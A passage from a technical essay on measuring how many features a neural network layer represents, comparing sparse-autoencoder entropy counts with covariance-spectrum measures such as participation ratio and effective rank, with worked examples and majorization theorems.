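The share of live latents peaks at MLP 1, falls to its lowest value at MLP 3 and then recovers, much like the counts. It is only 12% to 20% for the attention outputs, which also had the lowest counts. Layers that represent more features may keep more latents alive, but differences in how well training worked could produce the same pattern, and F alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. F for MLP 1 also omits any features in the 15% of the variance that its dictionary leaves unexplained.

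Unlike the autoencoders in the derivation above, these were trained to minimise the length of the reconstruction error rather than its square. This removes the dependence on units, because the error and the penalty now grow in proportion when all activations do. Shrinkage remains but is no longer constant. For one active latent and λ = 0.1, it is about a tenth of the length of the part of x perpendicular to the latent's direction, so it is larger for poorly explained inputs.

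### How many inputs F needs

A latent that has not yet fired has no mass, so F tends to be too low when there are few inputs. For Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues used 20,000 texts, each cut to at most 512 characters, and report that F levelled off after 20,000 samples. Confirming this plateau would require a larger sample, because the data end where it is reported to begin.

F should still converge much faster than a count of active latents. Suppose a sample gives F = 5,000, and more data reveal 10,000 additional latents that share 1% of the mass equally. With A = 10,000, B = 5,000 and p = 0.01, the formula gives a new F of about 5,300, while the count of active latents grows by 10,000.

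Wider dictionaries need more data because each latent fires less often on average when the number of active latents per token is fixed. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, fixes that number at 50 and treats about 10% of latents staying silent over 100,000 tokens as satisfactory. Some of those silent latents respond to very rare inputs, while others failed in training and would not activate on any amount of data.

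### Dead latents

Latents that never fire add nothing to F, but they can lower it indirectly, because the remaining latents may each have to cover several features. Cunningham and colleagues found so many dead latents in some MLP dictionaries that the layer had more neurons than live latents. F would then be below the layer's width no matter how many features the network represented. In the early layers, however, a large fraction of latents were active, which is another reason for caution about the early peak in Pythia-70M.

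The number of dead latents can differ greatly between networks even when the autoencoder settings are identical. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost none on GPT-2 but over 70% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to the mean activation vector. In one of their examples, a neuron has a value near 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose encoder weight for that neuron is −0.01 starts with an input of −10, which the other neurons can rarely offset, so it almost never fires. A latent with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and fires on almost every input.

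A large mean can therefore distort F in two ways, by removing some latents and by giving others mass on every input. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean before training reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Researchers who compare F between networks should subtract each network's mean before training and report how many latents remain alive.

### Dense latents

Latents that fire on a large fraction of inputs can hold a large share of the mass. If one latent holds 30% of the mass and the others have an effective number of 5,000, the formula gives F ≈ 715. Removing that one latent from the count would raise F sevenfold, to 5,000.

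Dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, which is a reason not to leave them out as training errors. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. They took the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, removed the space these latents spanned from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, which learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents came back. Some dense latents track recognisable properties, such as a token's position in its sentence.

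Many of the dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because a latent's activation cannot be negative and a quantity that takes both signs needs two latents. F counts each pair as two items, even though both latents lie along nearly the same line. If two such latents split the 30% of the mass equally, F is about 880, compared with 715 when one latent holds all of it.

### Massive activations

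A few tokens with very long vectors can distort F as much as they distort the effective rank. If one token in 100 has activations 100 times as large as the rest, such tokens contribute about half of the total mass. F then depends heavily on how the dictionary reconstructs the single direction these vectors share.

Delisle and Tan found that TopK autoencoders usually reconstruct this direction from many partly aligned latents, whose components in other directions cancel out. Each of the ten language models they studied had between 38 and 106 such latents, and different training runs produced different ones. TopK does not penalize large activations, so it does not favor using a single well-aligned latent.

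The effect on F could be large. Suppose the latents for ordinary tokens have an effective number of 5,000 and hold half of the mass. F is 141 if one latent holds the other half and 1,140 if 65 equally active latents share it, even though the network and its activations are the same in both cases.

A penalty on activation makes the result more consistent between training runs, but it does not reduce the group to one latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 6% to 95%, and the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307.

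An autoencoder can have this problem even when its reconstruction score is good. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove that direction from the activations, train the autoencoder on what remains and add the direction back to its output. They did not compute F, but a count from such a dictionary would describe the rest of the activity without depending on how many latents share the dominant direction.

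## How the counts relate on the same activations

The pentagon, in which five latents are represented as evenly spaced directions in a plane, is the simplest case in which the counts disagree. The variance is 0.5 in every direction of the plane, so both covariance eigenvalues are 0.5 and the two singular values are equal. The participation ratio and effective rank are therefore both 2. Each latent fires alone on a fifth of the inputs, at strength 1, so the five activation masses are equal and the entropy count is 5.

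| Count | Shares | Value on the pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participation ratio | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| Eigenvalue effective rank | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| Singular-value effective rank | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| Dictionary entropy count (F) | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 5 |

The shares within each list are equal, so every order gives the same value for that list. The values 2 and 5 differ only because the first is a count of principal directions and the second is a count of latents. For a well-behaved dictionary, a theorem relates the two lists.

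### From latents to the covariance matrix

Suppose a dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly, apart from a constant offset. Suppose also that its directions all have length 1 and its latents are uncorrelated, so that on average a high activation of one makes a high activation of another neither more nor less likely.

For a unit direction d, the entry of the matrix ddᵀ in row a and column b is the product of d's coordinates a and b. This matrix is called the projector of d because multiplying a vector by it projects the vector onto the line along d. Its trace is the squared length of d, which is 1.

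The covariance matrix of a sum of latents includes one term for each latent's variance and one for each pair's covariance. When the latents are uncorrelated, only the variances v₁, v₂, … remain:

C = v₁d₁d₁ᵀ + v₂d₂d₂ᵀ + … + v_D d_D d_Dᵀ

Taking the trace of both sides shows that the latents' variances add up to the neurons' total variance. Dividing each latent's variance by this total gives the variance shares s₁, s₂, …, which we can compare with the normalised eigenvalues.

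The pentagon does not quite meet the third condition. Only one latent fires at a time, so each has a variance of 0.16 and each pair has a covariance of −0.04. Because the five directions add up to zero, the covariance terms have the same effect as raising every variance from 0.16 to 0.2. The equation therefore holds with 0.2 as the weight of each projector, and the five shares are equal with either value.

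### Why the spectrum gives a lower bound

One list of shares majorizes another if, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's k largest. The normalised eigenvalues always majorize the latents' variance shares, so the variance shares are at least as even.

To see why, take the k latents with the largest variances. Their directions span a subspace of at most k dimensions, which contains all the variance they produce. The remaining latents are uncorrelated with these, so they can only add variance there, and the subspace has a total variance of at least v₁ + … + v_k. This total is also at most the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, because no k-dimensional subspace has more variance than the one spanned by the top k principal directions. This is Ky Fan's maximum principle. *Characterizing mixing and measurement in quantum mechanics* (Nielsen) also uses it to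 compare matrices by how mixed they are.

The theorem comes from physics, where it describes which weights are possible when a matrix with non-negative eigenvalues that sum to 1 is written as a weighted sum of projectors. A covariance matrix divided by its trace is such a matrix. Nielsen proved in *Probability distributions consistent with a mixed state* that a list of weights is possible exactly when the eigenvalues majorize it, and credits Armin Uhlmann with the half of the result just derived. Physicists use complex vectors, but the argument above also applies to real activations because it needs only real variances.

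In Nielsen's proof, each latent's share is a weighted average of the normalised eigenvalues ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, with zeros added so that the two lists have the same length:

sᵢ = Bᵢ₁ℓ₁ + Bᵢ₂ℓ₂ + …

The weights B are the squared entries of an orthogonal matrix, so every row and every column of B adds up to 1. Because squaring is a convex function, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Applying this to each sᵢ and adding up the results gives

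s₁² + s₂² + … ≤ ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + …

One over the left side is the order-2 effective number of the variance shares, and one over the right side is the participation ratio, so the latents' count is at least the participation ratio. Because t ln t is also convex, the order-1 count is at least the eigenvalue effective rank. The same argument with powers of t covers the other orders.

If a layer has a participation ratio of 50, any dictionary that meets the three conditions has an order-2 variance count of at least 50, so it must have at least 50 latents.

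The bound does not apply to the singular-value effective rank, which uses a different list of shares. In the earlier example of four inputs and two neurons, the principal directions form a dictionary with variances of 4 and 1. The order-1 count of those variances is 1.65, which equals the eigenvalue effective rank but is below the singular-value effective rank of 1.89.

### The gap is overlap

At order 2, we can calculate the gap exactly. The participation ratio is tr(C)²/tr(C²), and the trace of the product of two projectors is the squared inner product of their directions. Expanding C² therefore gives

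1/PR = Σ sᵢ² + Σ sᵢsⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different latents. The first sum is one over the latents' own order-2 count, and the second measures how much their directions overlap. For the pentagon, the first sum is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. The squared inner products add up to 7.5, so the second sum is 0.04 × 7.5 = 0.3. The total is 0.5, which gives a participation ratio of 2.

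If all the directions are orthogonal, the second sum is zero. The latents' directions are then the principal directions, their variances are the eigenvalues, and the two counts agree at every order. At orders 1 and 2 they agree only in this case, but at order 0 they can also agree when the directions are not orthogonal, since three linearly independent directions give a rank of 3 whatever the angles between them.

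Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) also assume uncorrelated latents in their model of a layer in *Similarity of neural network representations in superposition*. They show that standard linear measures of similarity between two networks depend on both the features and the overlaps between feature directions. Two networks with identical features can therefore score as less similar than two that share only some features.

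When n features with nearly equal variances are stored along random directions in N neurons, the participation ratio of the neurons' activations is about nN/(n + N + 1). With 100 neurons, this is 50 for 100 features, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000. The count computed from the features' own variances is close to n. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 features therefore multiplies that count by about ten but raises the participation ratio of the activations by only 9%.

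### One covariance, any number of latents

The spectrum sets a minimum for the latents' count but no maximum. By the converse of the theorem, if the normalised eigenvalues majorize a list of shares, some set of unit directions with those shares produces exactly the same covariance matrix. Equal shares are as even as possible, so the eigenvalues always majorize them when there are at least as many latents as the rank. A covariance matrix of rank 2 can therefore come from 2, 3, 100 or a million equally weighted latents.

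Suppose each input activates one of m equally frequent features at strength 1, and the feature directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. The covariance eigenvalues are then both 0.5 for any m of 3 or more, so all three spectral counts are 2. F, however, is 3 for a triangle, 5 for a pentagon and 100 for a hundred-sided polygon.

Different numbers of latents can also produce the same covariance matrix when its eigenvalues are unequal. The two-neuron example has eigenvalues of 4 and 1. Three uncorrelated latents, each with variance 5/3, can produce the same matrix if one lies along the first principal direction and the other two lie 33.2° from it, one on each side. The squared cosine of that angle is 0.7 and its squared sine is 0.3. The variance along the first principal direction is then 5/3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 4, and the variance perpendicular to it is 5/3 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 1. The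 covariance between the two directions is zero because the contributions of the two tilted latents cancel.

Signal-processing researchers reached the same theorem independently of the physicists. They call a set of vectors that spans a space a frame, and they often want a frame with a given spectrum whose vectors have given lengths. *Constructing finite frames of a given spectrum and set of lengths* (Cahill, Fickus and colleagues, 2011) covers both real and complex vectors, so the converse applies to activations, which are real.

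They first scale each direction by its latent's standard deviation and tabulate the inner products of the scaled directions. The table's diagonal entries are the latents' variances, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of C. By the Schur–Horn theorem, a table with a given diagonal and given eigenvalues exists exactly when the eigenvalues majorize the diagonal. Cahill and colleagues also give a procedure that can construct every solution one vector at a time. *The fundamentals of Spectral Tetris frame constructions* (2014) gives the equal-weight case as a corollary.

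*Flag manifolds, spaces of frames, and connectedness properties* (Mare, 2026) describes the possible lists of shares as a polytope whose corners are all the reorderings of the eigenvalues, including any added zeros. For three latents and normalised eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2, the polytope is a hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of (0.8, 0.2, 0). Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 lie inside it, but shares of 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05 do not, because no latent can have more variance than the largest principal direction.

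The converse concerns only the covariance matrix, not the full set of activation vectors. A scatter plot would distinguish the triangle, which has three points, from the pentagon, which has five. Sparse autoencoders can use such differences, but the covariance matrix does not preserve them.

### When directions repeat

The converse allows several latents to share a direction, and some lists of shares are possible only if they do. *How to mix a density matrix* (Bengtsson and Ericsson, 2002) gives the example of eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/2 with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The eigenvalues majorize these shares, so a solution exists. The latent with half of the variance accounts for all the variance along its own direction, so the other two must be perpendicular to it. In a plane, this means they share a direction.

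Opposite directions have the same projector, so these two latents could point in opposite directions along that line. If three latents shared the second half of the variance, at least two would have to point in the same direction.

For equal shares and a rank of at least 2, no two latents need to share a line. Suppose two latents lie along the same line and a third along a different one. In the plane that contains all three, the sum of their projectors depends only on the sum of three unit arrows drawn at twice the latents' angles. If we join the arrows end to end and fix the two outer ends, their sum stays the same but the chain can still flex, so the three latents can turn without changing the covariance matrix. Almost any new position separates the repeated pair without creating another repeat. Repeating this step eventually gives every latent its own line.

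*Toric Symplectic Geometry and Full Spark Frames* (Needham and Shonkwiler, 2021) proves a stronger result for complex vectors when there are more vectors than dimensions. If all the majorization inequalities up to the dimension d of the space are strict, then in almost every solution any d of the vectors are linearly independent, so no two vectors share a line when d is at least 2. Needham and Shonkwiler leave the real case open but consider a similar result very plausible. For real vectors with equal shares and equal eigenvalues, *Connectivity and Irreducibility of Algebraic Varieties of Finite Unit Norm Tight Frames* (2013) confirms that solutions with this property exist whenever there are at least d vectors.

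Bengtsson and Ericsson conjectured that, for complex vectors and a matrix of rank M, with M at least 2, distinct directions are possible unless the M − 1 largest shares have exactly the same sum as the M − 1 largest eigenvalues. In that case all the other latents must lie along one line, as in their example.

Even if no two latents can share a line, a covariance matrix of rank 2 or more is compatible with arbitrarily many equally weighted latents, so its spectrum does not give an upper bound on the number of latents.

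### Correlated latents

Trained dictionaries rarely meet the three conditions, and F weights latents by mean activation instead of variance. Each unmet condition can change how F compares with the spectral counts, and so can the weighting.

Suppose two latents have orthogonal directions and always fire together at equal strength. The activation vector then moves along a single line, so all the spectral counts are 1. The latents have equal activation masses, so F is 2. Bereska and colleagues suggest that latents that always fire together probably come from splitting a single feature, in which case F is too high.

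Partial correlation has a smaller effect. If the two latents have equal variance and correlation ρ, the earlier formula for correlated neurons gives a participation ratio of 2/(1 + ρ²). The ratio is 2 when ρ is 0, 1.6 when ρ is 0.5, and 1.10 when ρ is 0.9. F depends only on each latent's total activation, so it stays at 2 if the two totals stay equal.

The lower bound holds even when the latents are correlated, as long as their directions are orthogonal. The latents' variances are then the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix in rotated coordinates, and the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix majorize its diagonal.

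The bound can fail when latents are correlated and their directions overlap. Suppose three uncorrelated latents have orthogonal directions and a variance of 1 each. Two more latents point in opposite directions along a fourth axis and always fire at the same strength, with a variance of 100 each. Their contributions cancel exactly, so the activity fills three dimensions and every spectral count is 3. But the cancelling pair has 200 of the 203 units of latent variance, so the order-1 count of the variance shares is only 2.17.

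A sparsity penalty on total activation would remove this pair, since the pair adds to the total and contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Partial cancellation does occur, for example in the TopK autoencoders that Delisle and Tan studied.

### Mean activation instead of variance

The theorem concerns variance shares, while F uses shares of mean activation, so F can be lower than the spectral counts even when all three conditions hold.

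Suppose two independent latents have orthogonal directions. One alternates between 9 and 11, so its mean is 10 and its variance is 1. The other is 0 on 80% of inputs and 2.5 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.2 × 6.25 − 0.25 = 1. Every spectral count is 2 because the variances are equal. The activation masses are 10/10.5 and 0.5/10.5, or about 95% and 5%, so F ≈ 1.21.

F can also be higher than the spectral counts for the same reason. Suppose one latent fires on 10% of inputs at strength 1 and another fires on 1% of inputs at strength 10. Both have a mean activation of 0.1, so F is 2. Their variances are 0.09 and 0.99, because variance depends on the square of the strength. If their directions are orthogonal and they fire independently, the participation ratio is 1.18, the eigenvalue effective rank is 1.33 and the singular-value effective rank is 1.72.

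A latent that fires at strength a on a small fraction p of inputs has a mean of pa and a variance of about pa². When all latents are rare and fire at about the same strength, each one's share of the total mean therefore nearly equals its share of the total variance. The two shares differ most for latents that are almost always on, because a constant activation adds to the mean but not to the variance.

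The autoencoder's design affects how many such latents there are. Bereska and colleagues omit the decoder bias, a constant vector that many autoencoders add to every reconstruction. The latents must then supply any offset in the layer's mean activation, which adds to their mass but does not affect the centred spectrum.

Researchers can separate this effect from the others by also computing the exponential entropy of the latents' variance shares. This number differs from F because of the choice of weights, and from the eigenvalue effective rank because of overlap, correlation, direction lengths and reconstruction error.

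### Directions of unequal length

Doubling the length of a latent's direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction and the spectral counts unchanged, but it can change F. For two independent latents with orthogonal unit directions and identical activation patterns, every count is 2. Rescaling one latent this way changes the masses to 1/3 and 2/3, and F falls to 1.89. With a factor of ten instead of two, F falls to 1.36.

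The variance shares are even more sensitive, because halving an activation divides its variance by four. The shares become 0.2 and 0.8, and their order-2 count is 1.47. This is below the participation ratio of 2, so the theorem's lower bound no longer holds.

Both problems disappear if we multiply each latent's activation by the length of its direction before computing the shares. Normalising the directions during training, as Cunningham and colleagues do, has the same effect. Bereska and colleagues use the same vector for each latent's direction and its encoder weights. Lengthening that vector raises the latent's activation, so a smaller activation can't simply offset a longer direction.

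### Activity the dictionary misses

The spectral counts describe the original activations, but F describes only what the dictionary captures. If four orthogonal directions have equal variance and the dictionary has latents for only two of them, the spectral counts are 4 and F is at most 2.

Even a fairly good reconstruction can leave a large gap, because the missing variance may be spread over many weak directions. Suppose that in a layer of 1,000 neurons, ten principal directions each have 9% of the variance and the other 990 share the remaining 10% equally. A dictionary with ten equally active latents, one for each strong direction, explains 90% of the variance.

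| Count | Value |
| --- | --- |
| F | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 12.3 |
| Eigenvalue effective rank | 21.9 |
| Singular-value effective rank | 587 |

The 990 weak directions separate the three spectral counts, much as weak directions separated the two effective ranks at layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B.

Researchers can also compute the spectral counts from the reconstructed activations to see how much of the gap comes from reconstruction error. In this example, if the ten latents are uncorrelated and have equal variance, all three spectral counts of the reconstruction are 10, the same as F.

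### What moves each count

The table covers centred activations and assumes that everything not mentioned in a row stays fixed.

| Change | Spectral counts | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The directions of uncorrelated latents overlap more | The participation ratio falls, and the effective ranks usually do too | No change |
| Two orthogonal latents with equal variance become more correlated | Fall | No change |
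| A latent gains a constant offset | No change | Falls if the latent already has the most mass, and may rise otherwise |
| A latent fires more rarely but more strongly, with the same mean | Fall if its direction already dominates, and may rise otherwise | No change |
| A latent's direction doubles in length and its activation halves | No change | Rises or falls, depending on the latent's mass |
| Two latents with the same direction replace one and divide its inputs between them | No change | Rises |
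| The activity gains many weak directions that the dictionary misses | The singular-value effective rank rises most and the participation ratio least | No change |

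## Whether a count can exceed the width

A layer's spectral counts cannot exceed its width N, but the dictionary entropy count F can. The limit on the spectral counts follows from three premises.

1. An effective number never rises with its order, so at any order it is at most the order-0 value, which is the number of non-zero shares.
2. In a spectral count, the non-zero shares are the non-zero eigenvalues or singular values, and their number is the rank of the matrix.
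3. A matrix with N columns has a rank of at most N.

The argument applies to every order, both effective ranks, and centred and uncentred data, and it requires no assumptions about features. F satisfies the first premise, but each of its shares belongs to a latent, so its upper limit is the number of latents that fire, which can be far larger than N.

Measured spectral counts range from close to the limit to far below it. Wang and colleagues found singular-value effective ranks in the residual stream of about 90% of the width, which was 4,096. They also trained dictionaries of up to 65,536 latents on three of the layers they measured. In the worst case 61% of those latents were dead, which left about 25,000, enough for F to reach six times the width.

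*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) removed a few small subspaces tied to next-token prediction from the residual stream and computed the participation ratio of the rest. On one set of prompts, the ratio was between 33 and 65, depending on the model, although the remaining space had thousands of dimensions. The width of layers like these is an upper limit on the participation ratio but a poor estimate of it, and wider models did not have higher ratios.

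### Eigenvalues of the latent activations

Bereska and colleagues considered counting features from covariance eigenvalues but rejected the idea. They argue that expanding N neurons into more than N latents still gives a covariance matrix of rank at most N, so its eigenvalues could never reveal more than N features. They had hoped to use the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix to find latents that always fire together, but gave this up because of the supposed limit.

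Whether the limit applies depends on where in the autoencoder the vectors come from. When feature 1 of the pentagon is active, the encoder's output before the ReLU is (1, 0, −1.618, −1.618, 0), and the ReLU turns it into (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The other features give the same numbers in rotated positions.

| Vectors in the pentagon | Rank, centred | Rank, uncentred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer activations | 2 | 2 |
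| Encoder output before the ReLU | 2 | 3 |
| Latent activations after the ReLU | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstructions | 2 | 2 |

Before the ReLU, the encoder only multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a bias. Multiplying by a matrix cannot raise the rank, and the bias can add at most one dimension, which centring removes. The centred pre-ReLU values therefore span at most N dimensions, where N is the layer's width. The reconstructions have the same limit because they are vectors in the layer's own N-dimensional space.

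The ReLU is not linear, so the argument does not extend past it. The five latent vectors in the pentagon each have a single 1, in a different position. The average product of two different latents is therefore 0, and the average square of each latent is 1/5. The uncentred matrix of these averages has five eigenvalues of 1/5, so all its spectral counts are 5. Centring changes the diagonal entries to 0.16 and the others to −0.04. Because the five latents always add up to 1, they have no variance along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the other four eigenvalues remain 1/5. The counts are then 4, which is twice the width.

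The counts still exceed the width without the bias. Applying the ReLU to the plain inner products gives (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309) for feature 1. The rank is again 5 before centring and 4 after, and the centred participation ratio is 2.68.

The claim by Bereska and colleagues therefore holds for the layer's activations but not for the latent activations from which they compute F. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) already computes an effective rank from latent activations, using the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, where each row of Z holds the latent activations for one input.

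Such a count would remove some duplicate latents, as Bereska and colleagues wanted. If two latents always fire together at equal strength, ZᵀZ has one non-zero eigenvalue for the pair, so the pair counts as 1, while F counts it as 2. But if two latents share a direction and never fire on the same input, the pair has two non-zero eigenvalues, and the duplicate remains in the count.

### Layers that expand their input

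Some brain circuits also pass signals from a small group of neurons to a larger one through a nonlinear step, as when mossy fibres in the cerebellum send signals to granule cells. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* models a small region of this circuit, with about 180 mossy fibre terminals and 480 granule cells that each receive input from four terminals.

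The participation ratio of the larger layer cannot exceed that layer's width, but it can exceed the participation ratio of the input. Suppose a single input neuron takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Their activations are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). Each has a variance of 2/9 and their covariance is −1/9, so the participation ratio is (4/9)²/(10/81) = 1.6, compared with 1 for the input. Without the ReLU, the participation ratio would stay at 1 however many neurons received the signal.

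According to *Frozen algorithms*, a review of how wiring affects learning, these circuits can separate correlated inputs by embedding them in a higher-dimensional space. It describes a model relating the dimensionality of the larger layer to the number of connections per neuron and the strength of inhibition. Higher dimensionality makes associations easier to learn.

Adding neurons doesn't necessarily make every pattern more complex. *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry* argues that the cerebellum can separate overlapping paths of activity while keeping their low-dimensional shape. The participation ratio computed over all contexts together could then rise while the ratio within each context stayed low.

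The bias-corrected participation ratio of Chun and colleagues can exceed the number of recorded neurons. If 100 recorded neurons come from a population whose activity fills 500 dimensions, the corrected estimate should be near 500. This does not violate the rank bound, because that population has at least 500 neurons.

In an artificial layer, researchers observe every neuron, so the true count is at most the layer's width, N. A corrected estimate can still exceed N by chance. Ignoring centring, if the sampled inputs all happened to produce orthogonal activation vectors, the corrected denominator would be zero and the estimate infinite. An estimate above N therefore suggests that too few inputs were sampled.

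### What follows when F exceeds N

If F exceeds N, more than N latents fire, and their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Bereska and colleagues go further and define superposition as F exceeding N. But superposition concerns the network's features, so F above N shows superposition only if the latents correspond to features that a decoder can recover.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores one feature on each. The dictionary splits each feature into three latents whose directions are 5° apart, and the six latents fire equally often on different inputs. F is then 6, three times the width, although the network stores only two features.

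One could reply that the three variants are features in their own right. This is harder to dismiss when the variants differ in meaning, and activations alone may not settle the question. For example, a single neuron could have an activation of −1, 0 or 1. A dictionary would give it one latent for positive values and one for negative values, so F is 2. The neuron might store two sparse features in opposite directions, which is superposition, or one signed quantity, such as whether a temperature is below, at or above normal. Both can produce the same activations with the same frequencies, so a count based on the activations cannot distinguish them.

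Dictionaries can also merge features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compared a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small with the directions of 83 concepts, and found that a handful of latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. In a toy model with known features, it found a good match for 22 features in a well-trained autoencoder, but for two of them the matched latent never fired when the feature was present. The test ignored the sign of the match, so two features stored in opposite directions could share a latent that fires for only one of them. Because F counts latents, whatever they correspond to, it can be too low as well as too high.

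Some evidence suggests that F = N can mark a real boundary. Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, to build networks that reverse or sort a sequence, then compressed the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The network for reversing sequences started with 45 dimensions, and F settled at about 12. Once the number of dimensions fell to F, further compression also reduced F, and performance eventually collapsed. The sorting network behaved the same way, with F at about 10. Networks trained from scratch gave the same values.

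Bereska and colleagues suggest that superposition failed here because the features were not sparse. Features that are often active together need separate dimensions, which would explain why performance suffers with fewer than F dimensions. The experiment supports F as a measure of the dimensions such tasks need. But F was never clearly above N, so the experiment does not test whether an F above N indicates superposition.

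### Superposition with F below N

A layer can also store many more features than it has neurons while F stays below N. Suppose a layer of ten neurons stores 100 features with different unit directions. Each input activates one feature at strength 1. One feature is active on 90% of inputs, and the other 99 share the remaining 10% equally.

The activation masses are then 0.9 for the common feature and 0.1/99 for each of the others. The entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 990 = 0.095 + 0.690 = 0.785, so F is e^0.785 ≈ 2.2. This is less than a quarter of the width, so by the definition based on F, the network would have no superposition.

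A decoder can nevertheless read all 100 features without error. Let c be the largest inner product between two different feature directions, which is below 1 because the directions are distinct. For each feature, the decoder takes the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, subtracts c, divides by 1 − c and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 for the active feature and 0 for every other. The read-out rule for the pentagon is the same rule with c = 0.309.

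The order-0 count would be 100 here, but it would give full weight to every duplicate and every latent that fires by accident, which an effective number is meant to discount.

### Counting what a decoder can read

Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree, which counts the features that a decoder can recover. It is defined for a chosen class of decoders, such as linear ones, and a tolerance ε. A decoder recovers a feature if its mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the feature's variance. The packing degree is the size of the largest set of features that one decoder in the class can recover, divided by N. Each feature in the set must also overlap with at least one other, so a layer with only orthogonal features has a packing degree of 0, not 1.

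Their example is the earlier single neuron with activation x = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The ReLU decoder's squared error on each feature is 1 when both features are 1, which happens with probability p², and 0 otherwise. Each feature's variance is p(1 − p), so the decoder misses a fraction p/(1 − p) of it. This is within the tolerance ε when p is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is 1/11 for a tolerance of 10%.

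The best linear decoder recovers only half of the feature's variance for every p. The fraction recovered is the squared correlation between the feature and x, which is 1/2 because the feature has variance p(1 − p), x has variance 2p(1 − p), and their covariance is p(1 − p).

A nonlinear decoder can improve slightly on the ReLU if, when x is 0, it outputs the probability that both features are present instead of 0. This is the best possible decoder, and it misses a fraction p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²).

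| p | Missed by the ReLU decoder | Missed by the best decoder | Missed by the best linear decoder | Packing degree with any decoder, ε = 10% | F/N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 5.2% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 23.5% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2 |

Positive and negative activations are equally common, so a dictionary with one latent for each sign always has F = 2. The packing degree falls to 0 when the features occur together too often for a decoder to separate them. The two measures agree in the pentagon, because a ReLU decoder recovers all five features exactly and both ratios are 2.5.

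If the features are uncorrelated, the width limits the number that linear decoders can read, much as it limits the spectral counts. Rescaling the activity along each principal direction to a variance of 1 gives at most N uncorrelated variables. The fraction of a feature's variance that a linear decoder can recover is the sum of the feature's squared correlations with these variables. For any one variable, the squared correlations with all the features add up to at most 1, so the recovered fractions for all the features add up to at most N. At a tolerance of 10%, each readable feature contributes at least 0.9 to this sum, so at most N/0.9 features are readable. In the example, a linear decoder recovers half the variance of each of the two features, which adds up to the limit of 1.

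This limit applies when the error is measured relative to the feature's variance. Shi and colleagues also cite a result for decoders that only have to keep each error below a fixed size. If at most k of n features are active at a time, such a linear decoder needs a width that grows only as k² log n, so n can be far larger than N. The two results are compatible because an error can be small compared with a feature's strength while its square exceeds the feature's variance. For example, a feature that is present on 1% of inputs at strength 1 has a variance of 0.0099. An error of 0.1 on every input is a tenth of the feature's strength, but its square is 0.01, which is more than the variance.

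The packing degree is a better test of superposition than F, but it is much harder to apply because researchers need a list of the network's features and the value of each on every input. They have this for toy models but rarely for trained networks. They could test a list of labelled concepts instead, but the result would depend on the list. For example, if two neurons store f₁ and f₂ separately, a linear decoder can also read f₁ + f₂, so a list that includes the sum would have three readable properties in two dimensions without any compression.

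### Discounting similar latents

F could be made less sensitive to duplicates without a list of true features. The Vendi Score of Friedman and Dieng is an effective number that discounts similar items. It uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. For latents with masses pᵢ, the method forms a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is

√(pᵢpⱼ) kᵢⱼ

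The score is the exponential of the entropy of this matrix's eigenvalues. If all the latents are completely different, the matrix is diagonal, its eigenvalues are the masses and the score equals F. Friedman and Dieng prove that merging two identical items leaves the score unchanged. A dictionary with three exact copies of each of two orthogonal directions would therefore score 2 instead of 6.

Pasarkar and Dieng extend the score to other orders by applying the order-q formula to the same eigenvalues. In their tests on collections with very uneven groups, low orders detected the rare groups better. This would matter for dictionaries because many of their latents fire rarely.

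The obvious similarity between two latents is the inner product of their unit directions, dᵢ·dⱼ. With this choice, the matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as

p₁d₁d₁ᵀ + p₂d₂d₂ᵀ + … + p_D d_D d_Dᵀ

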